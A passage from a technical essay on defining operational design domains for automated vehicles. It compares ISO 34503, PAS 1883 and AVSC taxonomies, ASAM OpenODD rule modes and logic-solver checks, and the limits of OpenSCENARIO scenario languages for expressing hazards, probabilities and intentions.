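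Other changes affect what a definition commits its author to. Below the top levels, Khastgir had written that an attribute "shall be classified into" the listed classes, while ISO mostly wrote that it "should at least be". In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so ISO made the list less binding and more openly extensible. But ISO also tightened the rules for extensions. Users who add an attribute must put it in the right place in the hierarchy and justify it, and every attribute needs an objective measure.

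ISO kept the rule on broad classes, now worded to cover all "predefined" subclasses. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD definition has to specify light rain. Under a new rule for zones, everything inside a zone that a developer names as part of the ODD belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. On a literal reading, a company that declares a fenced-off city district has accepted whatever occurs there, including things the taxonomy doesn't name, whereas declaring a broad class like "intersections" commits it only to the listed types. Developers who define their ODD by drawing a line on a map may not always realize that they have made this broader commitment.

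The standard distinguishes the target operational domain, where people will deploy the system, from the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition can list everything a vehicle may meet in the target domain. It therefore asks for an objective boundary and for a system that can carry out a fallback manoeuvre when conditions leave the ODD. Testers should check behaviour inside the boundary, across it and outside it. This is sensible, but the vehicle can react to leaving its ODD only if it can detect the condition that changed. If the boundary is defined by temperature and rain, for example, the vehicle gets no warning of a hazard that depends on neither.

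### Comparison with the six layers

Much of the taxonomy maps easily onto the urban version of the six-layer model. The table uses the branches of PAS 1883:2020, and ISO 34503 has the same main branches.

| Branch or attribute | Layer in the urban model |
|---|---|
| Road geometry, lanes, signs, surface material, junctions | 1 |
| Buildings, street lights, vegetation, tunnels, bridges | 2 |
| Roadworks and temporary signs | 3 |
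| Leaves, mud or rocks on the road | 3 |
| Refuse collection (a temporary structure in PAS 1883) | 4, for the lorry and the bins |
| Traffic, parked vehicles, the automated vehicle | 4 |
| Icy or wet surface (scenery in PAS 1883) | 5 |
| Weather, particulates, light | 5 |
| Connectivity | 6 |
| Regions and geofenced areas | None |

Geofences and regions don't fit the layer model, which covers only physically observable things. A geofence is a line on a map that can't be seen on the road, and a region matters mostly through its laws and customs. A school zone fits only through its signs. The layer model also excludes individual viewpoints, but some PAS 1883 attributes depend on them. PAS 1883 lists mirage as a surface condition, though whether a camera sees one depends on where the camera is. It also records whether the sun is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side.

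Conversely, layer 4 includes a position and a path for every road user, while the traffic branch of PAS 1883 includes only totals and types. The taxonomy can therefore describe the ice in the icy cut-in but not the gap between the two cars. ISO deliberately assigned the behaviour of other road users to the scenario. The taxonomy also omits the current colour of a traffic light, which is in layer 6. This is reasonable, because cars are not designed to operate only on green. A team that derives its test parameters from an ODD taxonomy alone will have plenty for road surfaces and weather, but will need another source for positions, manoeuvres and intentions.

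Like the layer model, PAS 1883 lists neither friction nor dirt on the vehicle's sensors. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle in an informative annex, outside the taxonomy itself.

### Starting from routes, or from manoeuvres

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an American industry group, took a different approach in its lexicon for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, published in April 2020, four months before BSI's specification. AVSC (2020) advised developers to map the actual routes first, record their features and local weather, test the system there, note what it cannot handle, and then write a description for the public. It considered a definition by road type impractical because people apply labels such as "arterial" inconsistently and a label leaves out too much about the individual road.

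This makes completeness easier to achieve, because the list needs to cover only forty particular streets, which somebody can drive along and inspect, rather than A-roads in general. But it has to be redone when the streets change or the fleet expands, and an inspection in June will not find winter hazards such as black ice. AVSC also stated that its lexicon was not comprehensive.

It did define temperature, hail, sleet and freezing rain. It described freezing rain as potentially exceptionally hazardous because the rain can coat surfaces with ice while the air is slightly above freezing. A developer who relies on ISO's new temperature attribute and stops the fleet at 0 °C would miss those cases. The icy-surface class covers the resulting ice, if the vehicle can detect it.

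The numbers in the two documents also differ. AVSC's heaviest rain class starts at 7.6 mm/h and so covers three of Khastgir's classes. AVSC lists an overcast day at about 1,075 lux, which PAS 1883 would class as "night or low-ambient lighting condition". Two companies that both declare "daylight only" could therefore disagree about whether an overcast afternoon counts.

AVSC and PAS 1883 also use the labels differently. AVSC wrote that "moderate rain" need not mean that the vehicle measures rainfall. The phrase can stand for how much the rain obscures the sensors, to give a passenger a rough idea of what to expect. PAS 1883 requires the system to monitor the ODD attributes while it drives, though a safety operator may do so during a trial.

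Krzysztof Czarnecki's 2018 operational world model predates both documents and has more room for detail. It is part of *WISE Drive*, a University of Waterloo framework for specifying driving behaviour whose eight reports run to more than 350 pages. One part of the model covers road structure, and the other covers road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions. Czarnecki also wrote a separate taxonomy of basic ODD terms and linked the world model to a catalogue of manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, an analyst asks which elements of the surroundings the vehicle might have to respond to. This provides a reason for listing each element, which a taxonomy tree alone does not. Khastgir's reading list includes the part on road structure but not the other part.

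Eight years later, Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, called the ODD standards a useful starting point for finding road hazards but said this work typically needs a far more refined and comprehensive ontology.

### Which domain do the taxonomies describe?

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objected to the name "ODD taxonomy". An ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever its engineers replace a sensor, but a taxonomy's list of road types and rain classes stays the same. Shakeri argued that ISO 34503 describes the operational domain (OD), the conditions that exist in the world, rather than an ODD.

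He defined the relationship formally. The OD has attributes *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, and each takes a value at every time and place. A statement restricts one attribute, for example "road type = motorway". An ODD specification is a finite set of such statements, and the ODD is the part of the OD in which the system can operate safely. An ODD can thus contain infinitely many conditions even though its specification is short.

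Shakeri's logic is mostly right. The same list can describe a village where no automated car will ever drive, and when a council writes an "ODD" for a shuttle it wants to buy, it is describing its own streets and what it requires there. ISO had partly drawn this distinction by defining the operational domain and its target and current variants, though it kept the old name for the taxonomy. But the relabelling doesn't fit every attribute. Shakeri's definition of the OD covers only the surroundings and the traffic, yet his own example includes the vehicle's maximum permitted speed, which is a limit on the system. The speed of the automated vehicle, an attribute in PAS 1883, doesn't fit his definition either.

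A French project tried to use one vocabulary for both purposes. Hedhli and Jouve (2022), in *Operational Design Domain*, built a three-level taxonomy for automated shuttles and delivery vehicles and marked each item at the lowest level as suitable for describing the ODD, the OD, test scenarios or some combination. Road category suits all three. The length of a stretch of road helps to describe a place but not what a system can do. The kinds of lane a vehicle can use belong to the ODD, while its permission to use lane 3 on a particular street belongs to the OD and to scenarios. So the two domains can share a structure and many attributes, but each also has attributes that the other lacks.

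The choice of name matters most for whether the list can be completed. People describing a design can finish the list because they know which restrictions they want to impose, but to describe the world they would have to know everything on the road that could affect the vehicle. Hedhli and Jouve marked the compass direction of a road as irrelevant to the ODD, since a car that can drive north can drive south, but in the same row they noted a possible link with low sun shining from straight ahead.

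## ASAM OpenODD: stating in code which conditions are in and out

A simulator or test database can use an ODD definition only if the definition is machine-readable. On 3 April 2025, ASAM released OpenODD 1.0.0, a standard for writing such definitions. The standard provides ways to describe both the ODD and the operational domain, including its target and current variants (ASAM, 2025).

The standard consists of a data model and exchange formats. The data model, drawn in the software notation UML, specifies how taxonomies and rules relate to each other. Engineers can write these in YAML (a text format made of indented names and values), in a spreadsheet, or in the OpenSCENARIO language. They can also convert a definition from one format to another.

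OpenODD is mainly a way to use taxonomies that people get from elsewhere or write themselves. A year before the release, Shakeri (2024) told an audience in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* that the project did not intend to develop another taxonomy. Cognisarc's *OpenODD DSL Documentation* describes an editor built on the standard, in which users define their own taxonomies and units and export everything as YAML. Two companies can therefore both use OpenODD and work from quite different lists. ISO 34503 remains the standard for human readers, and ASAM designed OpenODD primarily for computers.

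A concept paper explains the reasoning behind the rules. eMove360 (2022) reported the paper's publication in February of that year. Khastgir then proposed the project that turned the concept into a standard. The concept paper proposes two competing syntaxes. The keywords SUITABLE and UNSUITABLE below come from one of them and illustrate the ideas, not the released format.

### Rules, conditions and units

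A definition in the proposed syntax starts by naming the file that contains its taxonomy. Rules then include or exclude entries from it. One of ASAM's examples is the restriction that defeated the British checklist, a system that may use motorways only when it isn't raining:

`SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`

A rule that excludes motorways in rain can be written as the formula "if there is rain, the road is not a motorway". Conditions can also change a limit, such as the maximum speed in heavy fog.

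Once definitions are in code, a program can combine or compare them. In the concept paper's example, a city expects automated cars to cope with dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The car can handle at most medium traffic, no cyclists, and only sun or rain, so it is not allowed to drive itself there. The definitions also give different speeds, 60 km/h for the city and 50 km/h for the car, but ASAM explained that this is harmless because the city's figure is the speed of other traffic and the car's is its own top speed. A program that compared only the two numbers would wrongly report a problem.

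Every quantity needs a unit unless it is a pure ratio. This prevents engineers from confusing metres per second with kilometres per hour, but it can't catch a wrong number. Two of the concept paper's examples have contradictory versions, and a computer would accept all four definitions. The paper defines "too cold" as below 20 °C in the text and in one syntax, but as below −20 °C in the other. One version of its T-junction example requires traffic on the left, and the other forbids it.

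### What happens to everything the author left out

Few ODD definitions will mention every entry in a large taxonomy, so a definition needs a default for the rest. The usual pair of defaults comes from *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult. Anything the definition does not mention is outside the ODD in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode.

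The names are confusing because a restrictive definition lists what is allowed, while a permissive one lists what is banned. Connected Places Catapult mixed them up shortly after defining them, giving "Motorways only" as an example of permissive language.

ASAM explained the difference between permissive and restrictive modes with a blank ODD, a file that names a taxonomy and a mode but contains no rules. Suppose the taxonomy lists urban roads, several lane widths, three traffic densities, and sun, fog, rain and snow. The blank file allows all of these conditions in permissive mode, including dense traffic in snow, and none of them in restrictive mode, so the car may not drive anywhere.

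Omissions also have different effects in the two modes. An author who forgets lane width in permissive mode has accepted every width in the taxonomy, though ASAM doubted that an ordinary-sized car could manage a 1.5 m lane. An author who forgets the weather in restrictive mode has excluded all weather, so the system is never allowed to operate. Somebody will notice the missing weather when they first try to switch the system on, but the missing lane width may go unnoticed until the car reaches a narrow lane. This is a good reason to prefer restrictive mode, which the concept paper recommends as the overall default.

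However, restrictive mode offers less protection when the taxonomy changes. Suppose a new edition adds hail. An old permissive definition would now include hail, although nobody designed the system for it. If the old definition is restrictive, it would exclude hail, and a program that uses it to select tests would skip every scenario with hail, even if the cars do encounter it on the road. Connected Places Catapult concluded that neither mode prevents such errors and proposed tying each definition to a single version of its taxonomy.

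### Three situations and a fire hose

This section's example is a small ODD loosely based on Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which Shakeri also used as an example. Drive Pilot works in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h but not in tunnels, and it prompts the driver to take over in heavy rain. The example's taxonomy has four attributes, and the ODD has a rule for each. The lower speed limit in moderate rain is invented to show a conditional rule.

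- The road is a motorway.
- There is no tunnel.
- Rain is below 7.6 mm/h.
- Speed is at most 60 km/h, or at most 40 km/h if rain reaches 2.5 mm/h.

| Situation | Road | Tunnel | Rain | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle in slow traffic | Motorway | No | 1 mm/h | 55 km/h | Inside |
| Moderate rain in slow traffic | Motorway | No | 5 mm/h | 55 km/h | Outside |
| Dry, with a fire hose across the lane | Motorway | No | 0 mm/h | 30 km/h | Inside |

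The conditional rule excludes the moderate rain case, which would pass if the program checked rain and speed separately, because its rain value of 5 is below 7.6 and its speed of 55 is below 60.

The third result is wrong, or at least nobody decided on it. Firefighters have run a hose full of water across the lane, and driving over it could burst it or cut off their supply. The definition is a function that takes four values (road, tunnel, rain, speed) and returns "inside" or "outside". The hose changes none of these values, so the function must return the same answer with or without it.

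Changing the mode makes no difference, because a mode supplies a default only for an attribute that is in the taxonomy but missing from the definition. This definition mentions all four attributes in the taxonomy, and "hose" is not one of them.

Connected Places Catapult, by contrast, held that a feature missing from the taxonomy is clearly outside a restrictive ODD, because engineers are unlikely to have designed the system for something they did not foresee. It called the permissive case undefined. ASAM classed such a feature as outside the scope of the ODD in both modes, but added that in permissive mode it moves inside once someone adds it to the taxonomy.

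The Catapult reading makes sense as a contract, because after an accident a manufacturer could argue that it never promised to handle fire hoses. It fails as an instruction to a computer, because the program has no input for the hose. If applied strictly, it would also put the car outside its ODD on every real street, since any street contains something that no taxonomy names, such as a lost glove. Someone has to decide which unnamed things matter, and they cannot do that in advance for things they have not thought of.

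Formal definitions of the operational domain have the same limit. Shakeri criticized defining the operational domain as the sum of all current domains because this includes only what is already known. He instead defines it as the set of all combinations of values, 𝒟(*A*₁) × … × 𝒟(*A*ₙ), where 𝒟(*A*) is the set of values that attribute *A* can take. This is an improvement because it includes combinations that nobody has recorded, but if a hose is not one of the *n* attributes, no combination includes it.

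Connected Places Catapult also suggested adding an "other" entry at each level of the taxonomy, so that an author could exclude unusual junctions without naming them all. For the hose, an entry such as "other object on the road" would give the function a fifth input, which the definition could exclude. This is probably the most useful fix, but it moves the difficulty to the car's perception system, which would have to report a flat hose as an object and not mistake it for a crack or a painted line. The car would also need some way to ignore the glove.

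### What a yes or a no leaves out

ASAM wanted every situation to count as either inside or outside the ODD. This is useful because the software has to decide whether the driver may switch it on, and testers have to know whether a car that misbehaved was inside its ODD. If it was outside, the test does not count as failed. The NDS Association, which publishes a standard for navigation maps, uses the same simplification. A server combines road data, reports from the fleet and, where needed, human judgement, then marks individual roads and lanes as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED. A person at that server could close the lane with the fire hose even if the taxonomy had no entry for hoses, provided someone had reported the fire.

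This simplification discards information, though. If an ODD requires visibility of at least 150 m, then 151 m counts the same as 2 km, and 149 m the same as 20 m, although a camera that works at 151 m will almost certainly work at 149 m. Measuring distance from the boundary can recover some of this information. ASAM planned optional metrics of this kind, such as how many centimetres a lane fell short of the minimum width or how many seconds a car spent outside its ODD.

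Measurement error can also put a reading on the wrong side of a limit. If the true visibility is 165 m and the car's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 m, about 16% of its readings will fall below the 150 m limit. With one independent reading per second, the car would conclude about ten times a minute that it had left its ODD. Engineers can smooth the readings or set a higher limit for re-entry, but then the software uses a different boundary from the one in the document.

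Rare events are harder still. People do occasionally walk on motorways, after a breakdown for example, so a strict ban on pedestrians would end the ODD whenever one appeared. ASAM proposed a qualifier for such cases:

`SUITABLE Freeway EXCEPT WHEN Pedestrian@P8`

P8 is true when outside data indicate that pedestrians appear less than once in 10⁸ hours. The rule accepts a situation if the road is a freeway and either there is no pedestrian or P8 is true. Because the rate comes from statistics for a region or a time of day, a single sighting does not change the result, so the car doesn't keep leaving and re-entering its ODD. A rare pedestrian on such a freeway is inside the ODD, and the car has to handle one. The threshold looks very strict, since 10⁸ hours for a single stretch of road is about 11,400 years.

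A second proposed qualifier, C2, is true when the system detects pedestrians with at least 99% confidence. Adding it to the rule accepts even more situations, which the concept paper justifies on the grounds that reliable detection makes the risk acceptable. That seems too generous, because a car can detect a person in its lane with high confidence and still be unable to stop in time.

Even when a check correctly returns "inside", engineers may know little about the learned parts of the system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that an ODD's boundaries do not always match those of the data that matter to a learned component. For example, a motorway in light rain may satisfy every ODD rule while low sun and spray produce images unlike any in the training set.

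### Checking a definition with a logic solver

Small mistakes are easy to make when working out definitions by hand. One of Shakeri's slides specifies motorways without pedestrians but gives the resulting ODD as motorways with pedestrians. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that checks definitions automatically. The tool translates a YAML description into SMT-LIB, an input language for logic solvers, and passes it to the solver Z3. Z3 looks for variable values that make all the formulas true together. It returns "sat", for satisfiable, if it finds some, and "unsat" if none exist.

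The tool checks consistency by giving Z3 only the ODD and testing whether any situation could satisfy it. An ODD that requires a parking space to be both longer than 12 m and shorter than 10 m would fail this check. To check conformance, the tool adds the values of one current situation and tests whether they fit the ODD.

The published example is a parking assistant. It supports spaces that are more than 12 m long and on a curve, but not if the surface has a puddle or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The situation being checked is a snow-covered space 13 m long, on a curve and on the shoulder. Z3 returned "unsat", so the situation is outside the ODD. When Rafie and colleagues checked only the supported conditions, without the exclusions, Z3 returned "sat".

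They also ran 145 unit tests, which compared the tool's translations with expected outputs, and tried it on confidential material from a car manufacturer. When they checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. This is decent evidence that the translation works and that large definitions are manageable. They left fully matching the OpenODD YAML format to future work.

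The consistency check is easy to pass, because an ODD needs to allow only one possible situation. A blank permissive ODD passes because it has no rules that could contradict each other. The check also does not reveal missing entries. In the parking example, the formula excludes puddles and snow by name, but the surface variable can hold any text. If the input is "ice", the icy space on the shoulder counts as inside the ODD, unless the part of the tool that reads the input rejects the word first.

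A missing measurement can also produce a misleading "sat". If the description of the current situation omits the road surface, Z3 can fill in a dry one to satisfy the formula. The answer then means only that the car might be inside its ODD. A more careful engineer would also have Z3 search for values that violate the ODD, to check whether the car might be outside it.

Both checks work with the variables someone has declared, which fits ASAM's position that completeness can only be relative to a reference. One metric in the concept paper divides the number of attributes an ODD addresses by the number in its taxonomy, so the small motorway ODD above scores four out of four.

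## ASAM OpenSCENARIO: what a scenario language can and cannot express

An ODD definition covers the conditions in which a car may drive, but a simulation also requires a description of the other road users and what they do. ASAM publishes two standards for writing this description, OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenSCENARIO DSL. An engineer may think of a dangerous situation but be unable to test it because the language has no term for part of it or cannot express the relation that makes it dangerous, or because the simulator has no model of it.

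### A script format and a constraint language

An OpenSCENARIO XML file contains a storyboard divided into stories and acts. Within these, events define when something happens and actions define what happens. For example, a car changes lanes once it is a set distance ahead of another. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 1.4.0, on 19 May 2026 and intends the format mainly for predictable, highly precise scenarios.

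The other standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), is a programming language. Users state the constraints a run must satisfy and leave the rest to the software, so one file can cover many concrete scenarios. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026, mainly for large-scale safety testing.

The DSL appeared in July 2022 as version 2.0 of OpenSCENARIO. ASAM planned to merge it with the XML format by the end of 2024 but later made the two into separate, incompatible standards. Early in 2022, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, had complained that formats like OpenSCENARIO described scenarios quantitatively but lacked the concepts to describe them qualitatively. The DSL answers much of that complaint. It is also more compact. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO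 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, put a typical scenario at 150 to 300 lines in XML and 20 to 50 in the DSL, but they found that far more tools support XML.

### A cut-in in ten lines

The earlier cut-in, without the ice, looks roughly like this in the DSL. The example leaves out the line that imports ASAM's standard library.

```
scenario cut_in:
    ego, other: vehicle
    do parallel():
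        ego.drive(duration: 10s) with:
            speed(120kph, at: start)
        other.drive(duration: 4s) with:
            speed([80kph..100kph])
            lane(side_of: ego, side: right, at: start)
            lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
            position([15m..25m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

The first two lines name the scenario and declare two vehicles. "Ego" usually means the car under test. `do` introduces the behaviour, and `parallel()` makes both cars start at the same time, though they may finish at different times. `drive` is an action, and the lines after `with:` are modifiers that restrict how the car performs it. The other car starts one lane to the right of the test car and finishes in the test car's lane, 15 to 25 m ahead. Square brackets with two dots mark a range.

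A modifier with `at: start` or `at: end` applies only at that moment, and one without either applies throughout the action. The other car's speed must therefore stay between 80 and 100 km/h for four seconds, but it may vary within that range. An author who wants a steady speed can declare a speed `v`, limit it with `keep(v in [80kph..100kph])` and write `speed(v)`. Nothing restricts the other car after the four seconds, so to control what it does next, the author would add another phase with `serial`, which runs behaviours one after another.

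The code doesn't give the other car's starting position, so the software has to work it out. If it chooses a speed of 90 km/h and a final gap of 20 m, the test car will close 33 m in four seconds, so the other car must start about 53 m ahead.

### When the test car spoils the encounter

That calculation assumes that the test car holds 120 km/h, but the car's own software is driving it. If the software detects the other car early and brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the start, the gap at the merge will be 36 m, which is outside the permitted range. Under the rules in ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, the scenario then rejects the run as outside its scope, and the test car has neither passed nor failed. Without the words `at: start` after the test car's speed, any braking at all would lead to rejection.

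Discarding such runs is reasonable, but they are not a random sample. In many, the test car will have avoided the situation early by driving cautiously. The scenario also discards a run if the test car swerves off the road before the merge, and somebody has to look through the discarded runs to find that failure.

ASAM's *Annex A* includes example code for a Euro NCAP test of emergency lane keeping, a function that steers a car back when it drifts towards an overtaking vehicle. The code requires the tested car to finish in the other vehicle's lane, which a working system would prevent. Read literally, the scenario therefore excludes every successful run. ASAM does warn that its examples are not ready for simulation.

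In OpenSCENARIO XML, the trigger for an action may never fire. In ASAM's *11.1 Cut-in*, the test car drives at 100 km/h, and a second car starts 100 m behind it in the left lane at 110 km/h. When the second car is 20 m ahead, it cuts in along a prescribed path. It has to gain 120 m at 10 km/h, which takes about 43 seconds. If the test car speeds up to 109 km/h, gaining that distance takes over seven minutes. At 110 km/h, the second car never cuts in, and a script that checks only for collisions would record a pass.

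Scenario authors must also word such triggers carefully. *Scenario construction tips*, in the documentation for the simulator esmini, notes that distances in OpenSCENARIO XML are absolute, so "more than 20 m apart" is already true when the other car is 100 m behind. Its example adds a condition on headway time so that the trigger fires only when the other car is in front.

The DSL only partly avoids the problem of the missing encounter. If an author uses `wait` to hold back a manoeuvre until some event, a run in which the event never occurs may still match the scenario. ASAM suggests setting an upper time limit where this matters.

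### Things that have no name

The fire hose that the small ODD in the previous section could not handle is a good test of the DSL's vocabulary. According to the release-candidate text of ASAM's *8.7 Physical object actors*, the closest entry is `movable_object`, which covers things like rocks and balls. A scenario author can give the hose a position, a speed, a bounding box, a centre of gravity and one of nineteen named colours or "other". None of these properties distinguishes a hose full of water from a plank of the same size. The author can also refer to a 3D model of a hose, but each simulator's developers decide how it handles that reference.

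The level of detail is as uneven in the DSL as in PAS 1883. The DSL defines three types of trailer hitch, but `animal` has no field for species. A `person` can have the role `police` or `traffic_control`, which the six-layer model left to an annotation, but has no field for gaze, gesture or intention.

ASAM expected gaps of this kind. In ASAM's *8.1 Domain model introduction* (2026), it wrote that "no committee can predict all possible actors" and pointed users to an extension mechanism. Two lines are enough to add the hose:

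```
actor fire_hose inherits movable_object:
    under_pressure: bool
```

The new word is valid, but somebody still has to program what a simulator does when a wheel meets a hose under pressure. A second company might define its hose as a `stationary_object` with a diameter but no pressure. Neither company's software could run the other's files without extra work, and a regulator comparing their results on "hose scenarios" would be comparing different tests.

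Even `cut_in` can mean different things to different companies. ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction* uses it as an action in sample code, with a comment that it would need to be an extension or a scenario defined elsewhere. Suppose that, in tests at 120 km/h, one company counts any merge less than 25 m ahead as a cut-in, and another counts any merge within two seconds' driving distance, which is 67 m at that speed. A merge 50 m ahead would be a cut-in only for the second company. If both reported failures per thousand cut-ins, the second company's rate would probably be lower because its tests include many easy merges. When ASAM (2022) announced version 2.0, it expected future projects to consider adding useful extensions to the standard. This would fix such differences, but only for terms that enough members agree on.

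### Probabilities and beliefs

Some relations cannot be expressed even with a larger vocabulary. Each run either satisfies a DSL scenario or does not, so the scenario's constraints cannot express how often something happens across many runs. An author can allow gaps of 15 to 25 m but cannot use the core language to state that 70% of them are shorter than 20 m. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) confirms that the current version has no built-in distribution function for parameter values, so users have to call a function written outside the language.

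The older XML format does better here. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* lists normal, log-normal, uniform and Poisson distributions, among others, but each of these covers a single parameter independently of the rest. Suppose that 20% of drivers pull out slowly and 20% pull out close to the car behind, but only 0.5% do both, because slow drivers usually wait for more room. Independent distributions would produce the slow, close cut-in, which is the hardest combination for the test car, in 4% of tests, eight times too often. A scenario writer can get around this by listing complete sets of values taken from recordings, or by using a custom distribution that other companies' tools may not support.

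Beliefs are harder to express. Suppose a driver pulls out because she believes that the test car will slow down. In the DSL, the state of a scenario consists of the values of its actors' fields, so an author could add a true-or-false field called `expects_ego_to_brake` and let the driver pull out only when it is true. But the language has no operator for "believes that", so the author must write every rule that connects the field to what the driver can see or updates it when the test car accelerates. The author also cannot state that the driver would have waited if the test car had been closer, because that statement compares two possible runs and the rules for accepting a run apply to only one run at a time.

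### Legal code, different tests

Two tools can both follow the standard and still run different tests from the same ten-line scenario, because ASAM deliberately left open how a tool chooses among the runs that the scenario allows. One tool might always pick the hardest combination, 80 km/h and 15 m, and another the easiest, 100 km/h and 25 m. On ice, the test car would crash in the first tool's test and brake in time in the second's.

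Distances can also be measured in different ways. The *Annex A* code for a UN lane-keeping test includes a comment expressing uncertainty about whether the distance in a `position` statement runs from centre to centre. If it does, and both cars are 4.5 m long, a distance of 15 m leaves 10.5 m between the bumpers. The hardest cut-in then requires 5.9 m/s² of braking, instead of the 4.1 m/s² needed for a 15 m gap.

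Human reactions and sensor effects depend even more on the tool. ASAM's *8.6 Behavioral model* describes all models of actor behavior as implementation-specific and mentions a driver's aggressiveness only as an example of an attribute that users might define. According to the Eclipse Foundation's documentation, the simulator openPASS handles pedestrians internally as simplified vehicles, with a default number of gears. This is probably adequate for a pedestrian who crosses at a steady pace but a poor basis for tests in which one hesitates and steps back.

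The DSL also has no chapter on sensors. Gamage and Gamage's sample scenario places the sun 12 degrees above the western horizon, which is valid and clear. Whether the light dazzles the test car's camera depends on the simulator's camera model. A simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects will run the same scenario without any glare.

Gamage and Gamage built a compiler that turns DSL files into behaviour that the open-source simulator CARLA can execute. Older interpreters had failed with syntax errors on the finished standard library. The new compiler can create patches of road with different friction, which makes it possible to simulate the icy cut-in properly. In their demonstration, a truck overtakes the test car, cuts in and brakes hard. The speeds and distances in the set-up are single values or are calculated from single values, so the demonstration is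 good evidence that DSL code can run in CARLA but weak evidence that the compiler can choose sensibly within ranges. One line also multiplies 35 km/h by 10 km/h and stores the result as a speed. The product of two speeds is not a speed, so a stricter compiler could reasonably reject the file.

XML files have similar problems, although the format is more widely supported. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* marks catalogues of routes and trajectories as supported but warns that references to them may not work. The Japanese company TIER IV lists the ways its interpreter differs from the standard and from other companies' versions (TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support*).

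### What research languages add

Scenic, a research language that also works with CARLA, can express the missing probabilities. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and its author can make one random quantity depend on another, for example by making the gap depend on the speed. The software then draws scenes in the right proportions, provided the author's numbers are right. An outside sampling program can also supply some of the values, using feedback that Scenic passes on from earlier tests to concentrate on promising regions. Like OpenSCENARIO, Scenic still needs a model of the other driver.

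*Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, by Cui, Dicheva and colleagues, describes triggers and actions as sufficient for simple tests, such as approaching another car from behind, but unsuitable when several road users act at once. Their framework divides the road around the test car into numbered cells and describes a manoeuvre as a sequence of cells. For example, a cut-in from the left is the sequence 45, 21, 13, 9. An engineer can overlay this with the sequences of other cars, or search recorded traffic for it and export the matches to OpenSCENARIO XML.

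The cells are coarse, though. Each is as long as the distance the test car covers in a set time, for example one second. At 120 km/h that is 33 m, so gaps of 15 m and 25 m could easily fall in the same cell, even though on ice the car can crash with the shorter gap and stop safely with the longer one.

### Counting what gets lost

One could measure these limits directly by encoding a fixed set of crash reports and counting the facts that the language could not express. Nobody seems to have published such a count for OpenSCENARIO. Gamage and Gamage tick every entry in a checklist of features their compiler supports, but they took the entries from the standard, so the checklist cannot show what the standard lacks.

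They also describe tools that use language models to turn crash reports and other text into scenario parameters. Counting the valid files these tools produce would not measure the losses either, because a tool can always produce a valid file by leaving out details that are hard to express. If a driver in a crash report waved a pedestrian across, the file may contain only a stopped car and a walking person.

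The UN regulation requires the lane-keeping test to last at least five minutes, use both a car and a powered two-wheeler as the vehicle ahead, include a vehicle ahead that swerves, and have another vehicle driving close alongside. ASAM's code for the test covers two of these four requirements, the duration and the vehicle alongside. The vehicle ahead is always a car, and the swerving appears only in comments that suggest ways to write it. The current DSL has a motorcycle category and a modifier for sideways position that could cover the other two requirements, so the omissions come from how the code was written rather than from the language. ASAM labelled the code a snapshot from development.

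## Interaction, intention and time

A scenario file can contain a stopped car and a walking pedestrian without recording that the pedestrian walked because the driver waved. Lists of attributes represent such connections poorly, as they do what people are about to do and what happened a moment ago.

### Three definitions, each with a test

Two road users interact when at least one of them would have behaved differently if the other had acted differently. A tester can check for this in a simulator by running a scenario twice, changing only what the test car does, and seeing whether the other car's path changes. Nobody can do this with a recording, because it contains only one version of events.

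An intention is what a road user will do next if nothing gets in the way. It matters to a test when two road users have the same values on every listed dimension but then act differently. A tester can check this by collecting such cases and seeing whether knowing each road user's goal improves predictions of the next few seconds.

Temporal dependence means that the right action depends on the past as well as the present scene. A tester can demonstrate it with two histories that end in the same scene but require different actions. A description is Markov if its present values include everything from the past that still matters, so a scene description that is identical for both histories is not Markov.

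The traffic attributes in PAS 1883, such as density and flow rate, leave out how drivers respond to each other. Two motorway lanes can each have 20 vehicles per kilometre, all driving at 100 km/h, which gives a flow of 2,000 vehicles an hour. Drivers in the first lane make room when a car signals from the slip road, while drivers in the second close up. All the traffic attributes have the same values in both lanes, but merging is much harder in the second.

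The six-layer model leaves out interactions too, because it covers only what an observer could physically detect. Scholtes and colleagues count intentions among the "entities" of traffic, alongside vehicles and manoeuvres, but none of the six layers includes intentions.

### Two people at a kerb

A car approaches at 50 km/h, and a woman stands at the kerb, about to cross. On another day, a man stands in the same place, waiting for a bus. The list has the same entry for both, a pedestrian at that position with a speed of zero.

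If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 m to stop. If the woman steps out when the car is 15 m away, it must already have slowed to about 41 km/h to stop in time. It therefore has to start slowing before she steps out, based on what it can infer about her.

A tester could add a parameter for the moment when the person steps off the kerb and set it to "never" for the man. The campaign would then include both outcomes, but the two people would still look alike until one of them moved. On a real street, the woman might be turning towards the road and checking the traffic while the man looked at his phone. Without such clues in the simulation, a system that reads posture well cannot use that ability, and the safest policy is to slow down for everyone. The bus shelter in layer 2 is only a weak clue, since people also cross the road from bus stops.

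Slowing down may also change what happens. The man won't care, but the woman may take it as an invitation to cross if she has noticed the car.

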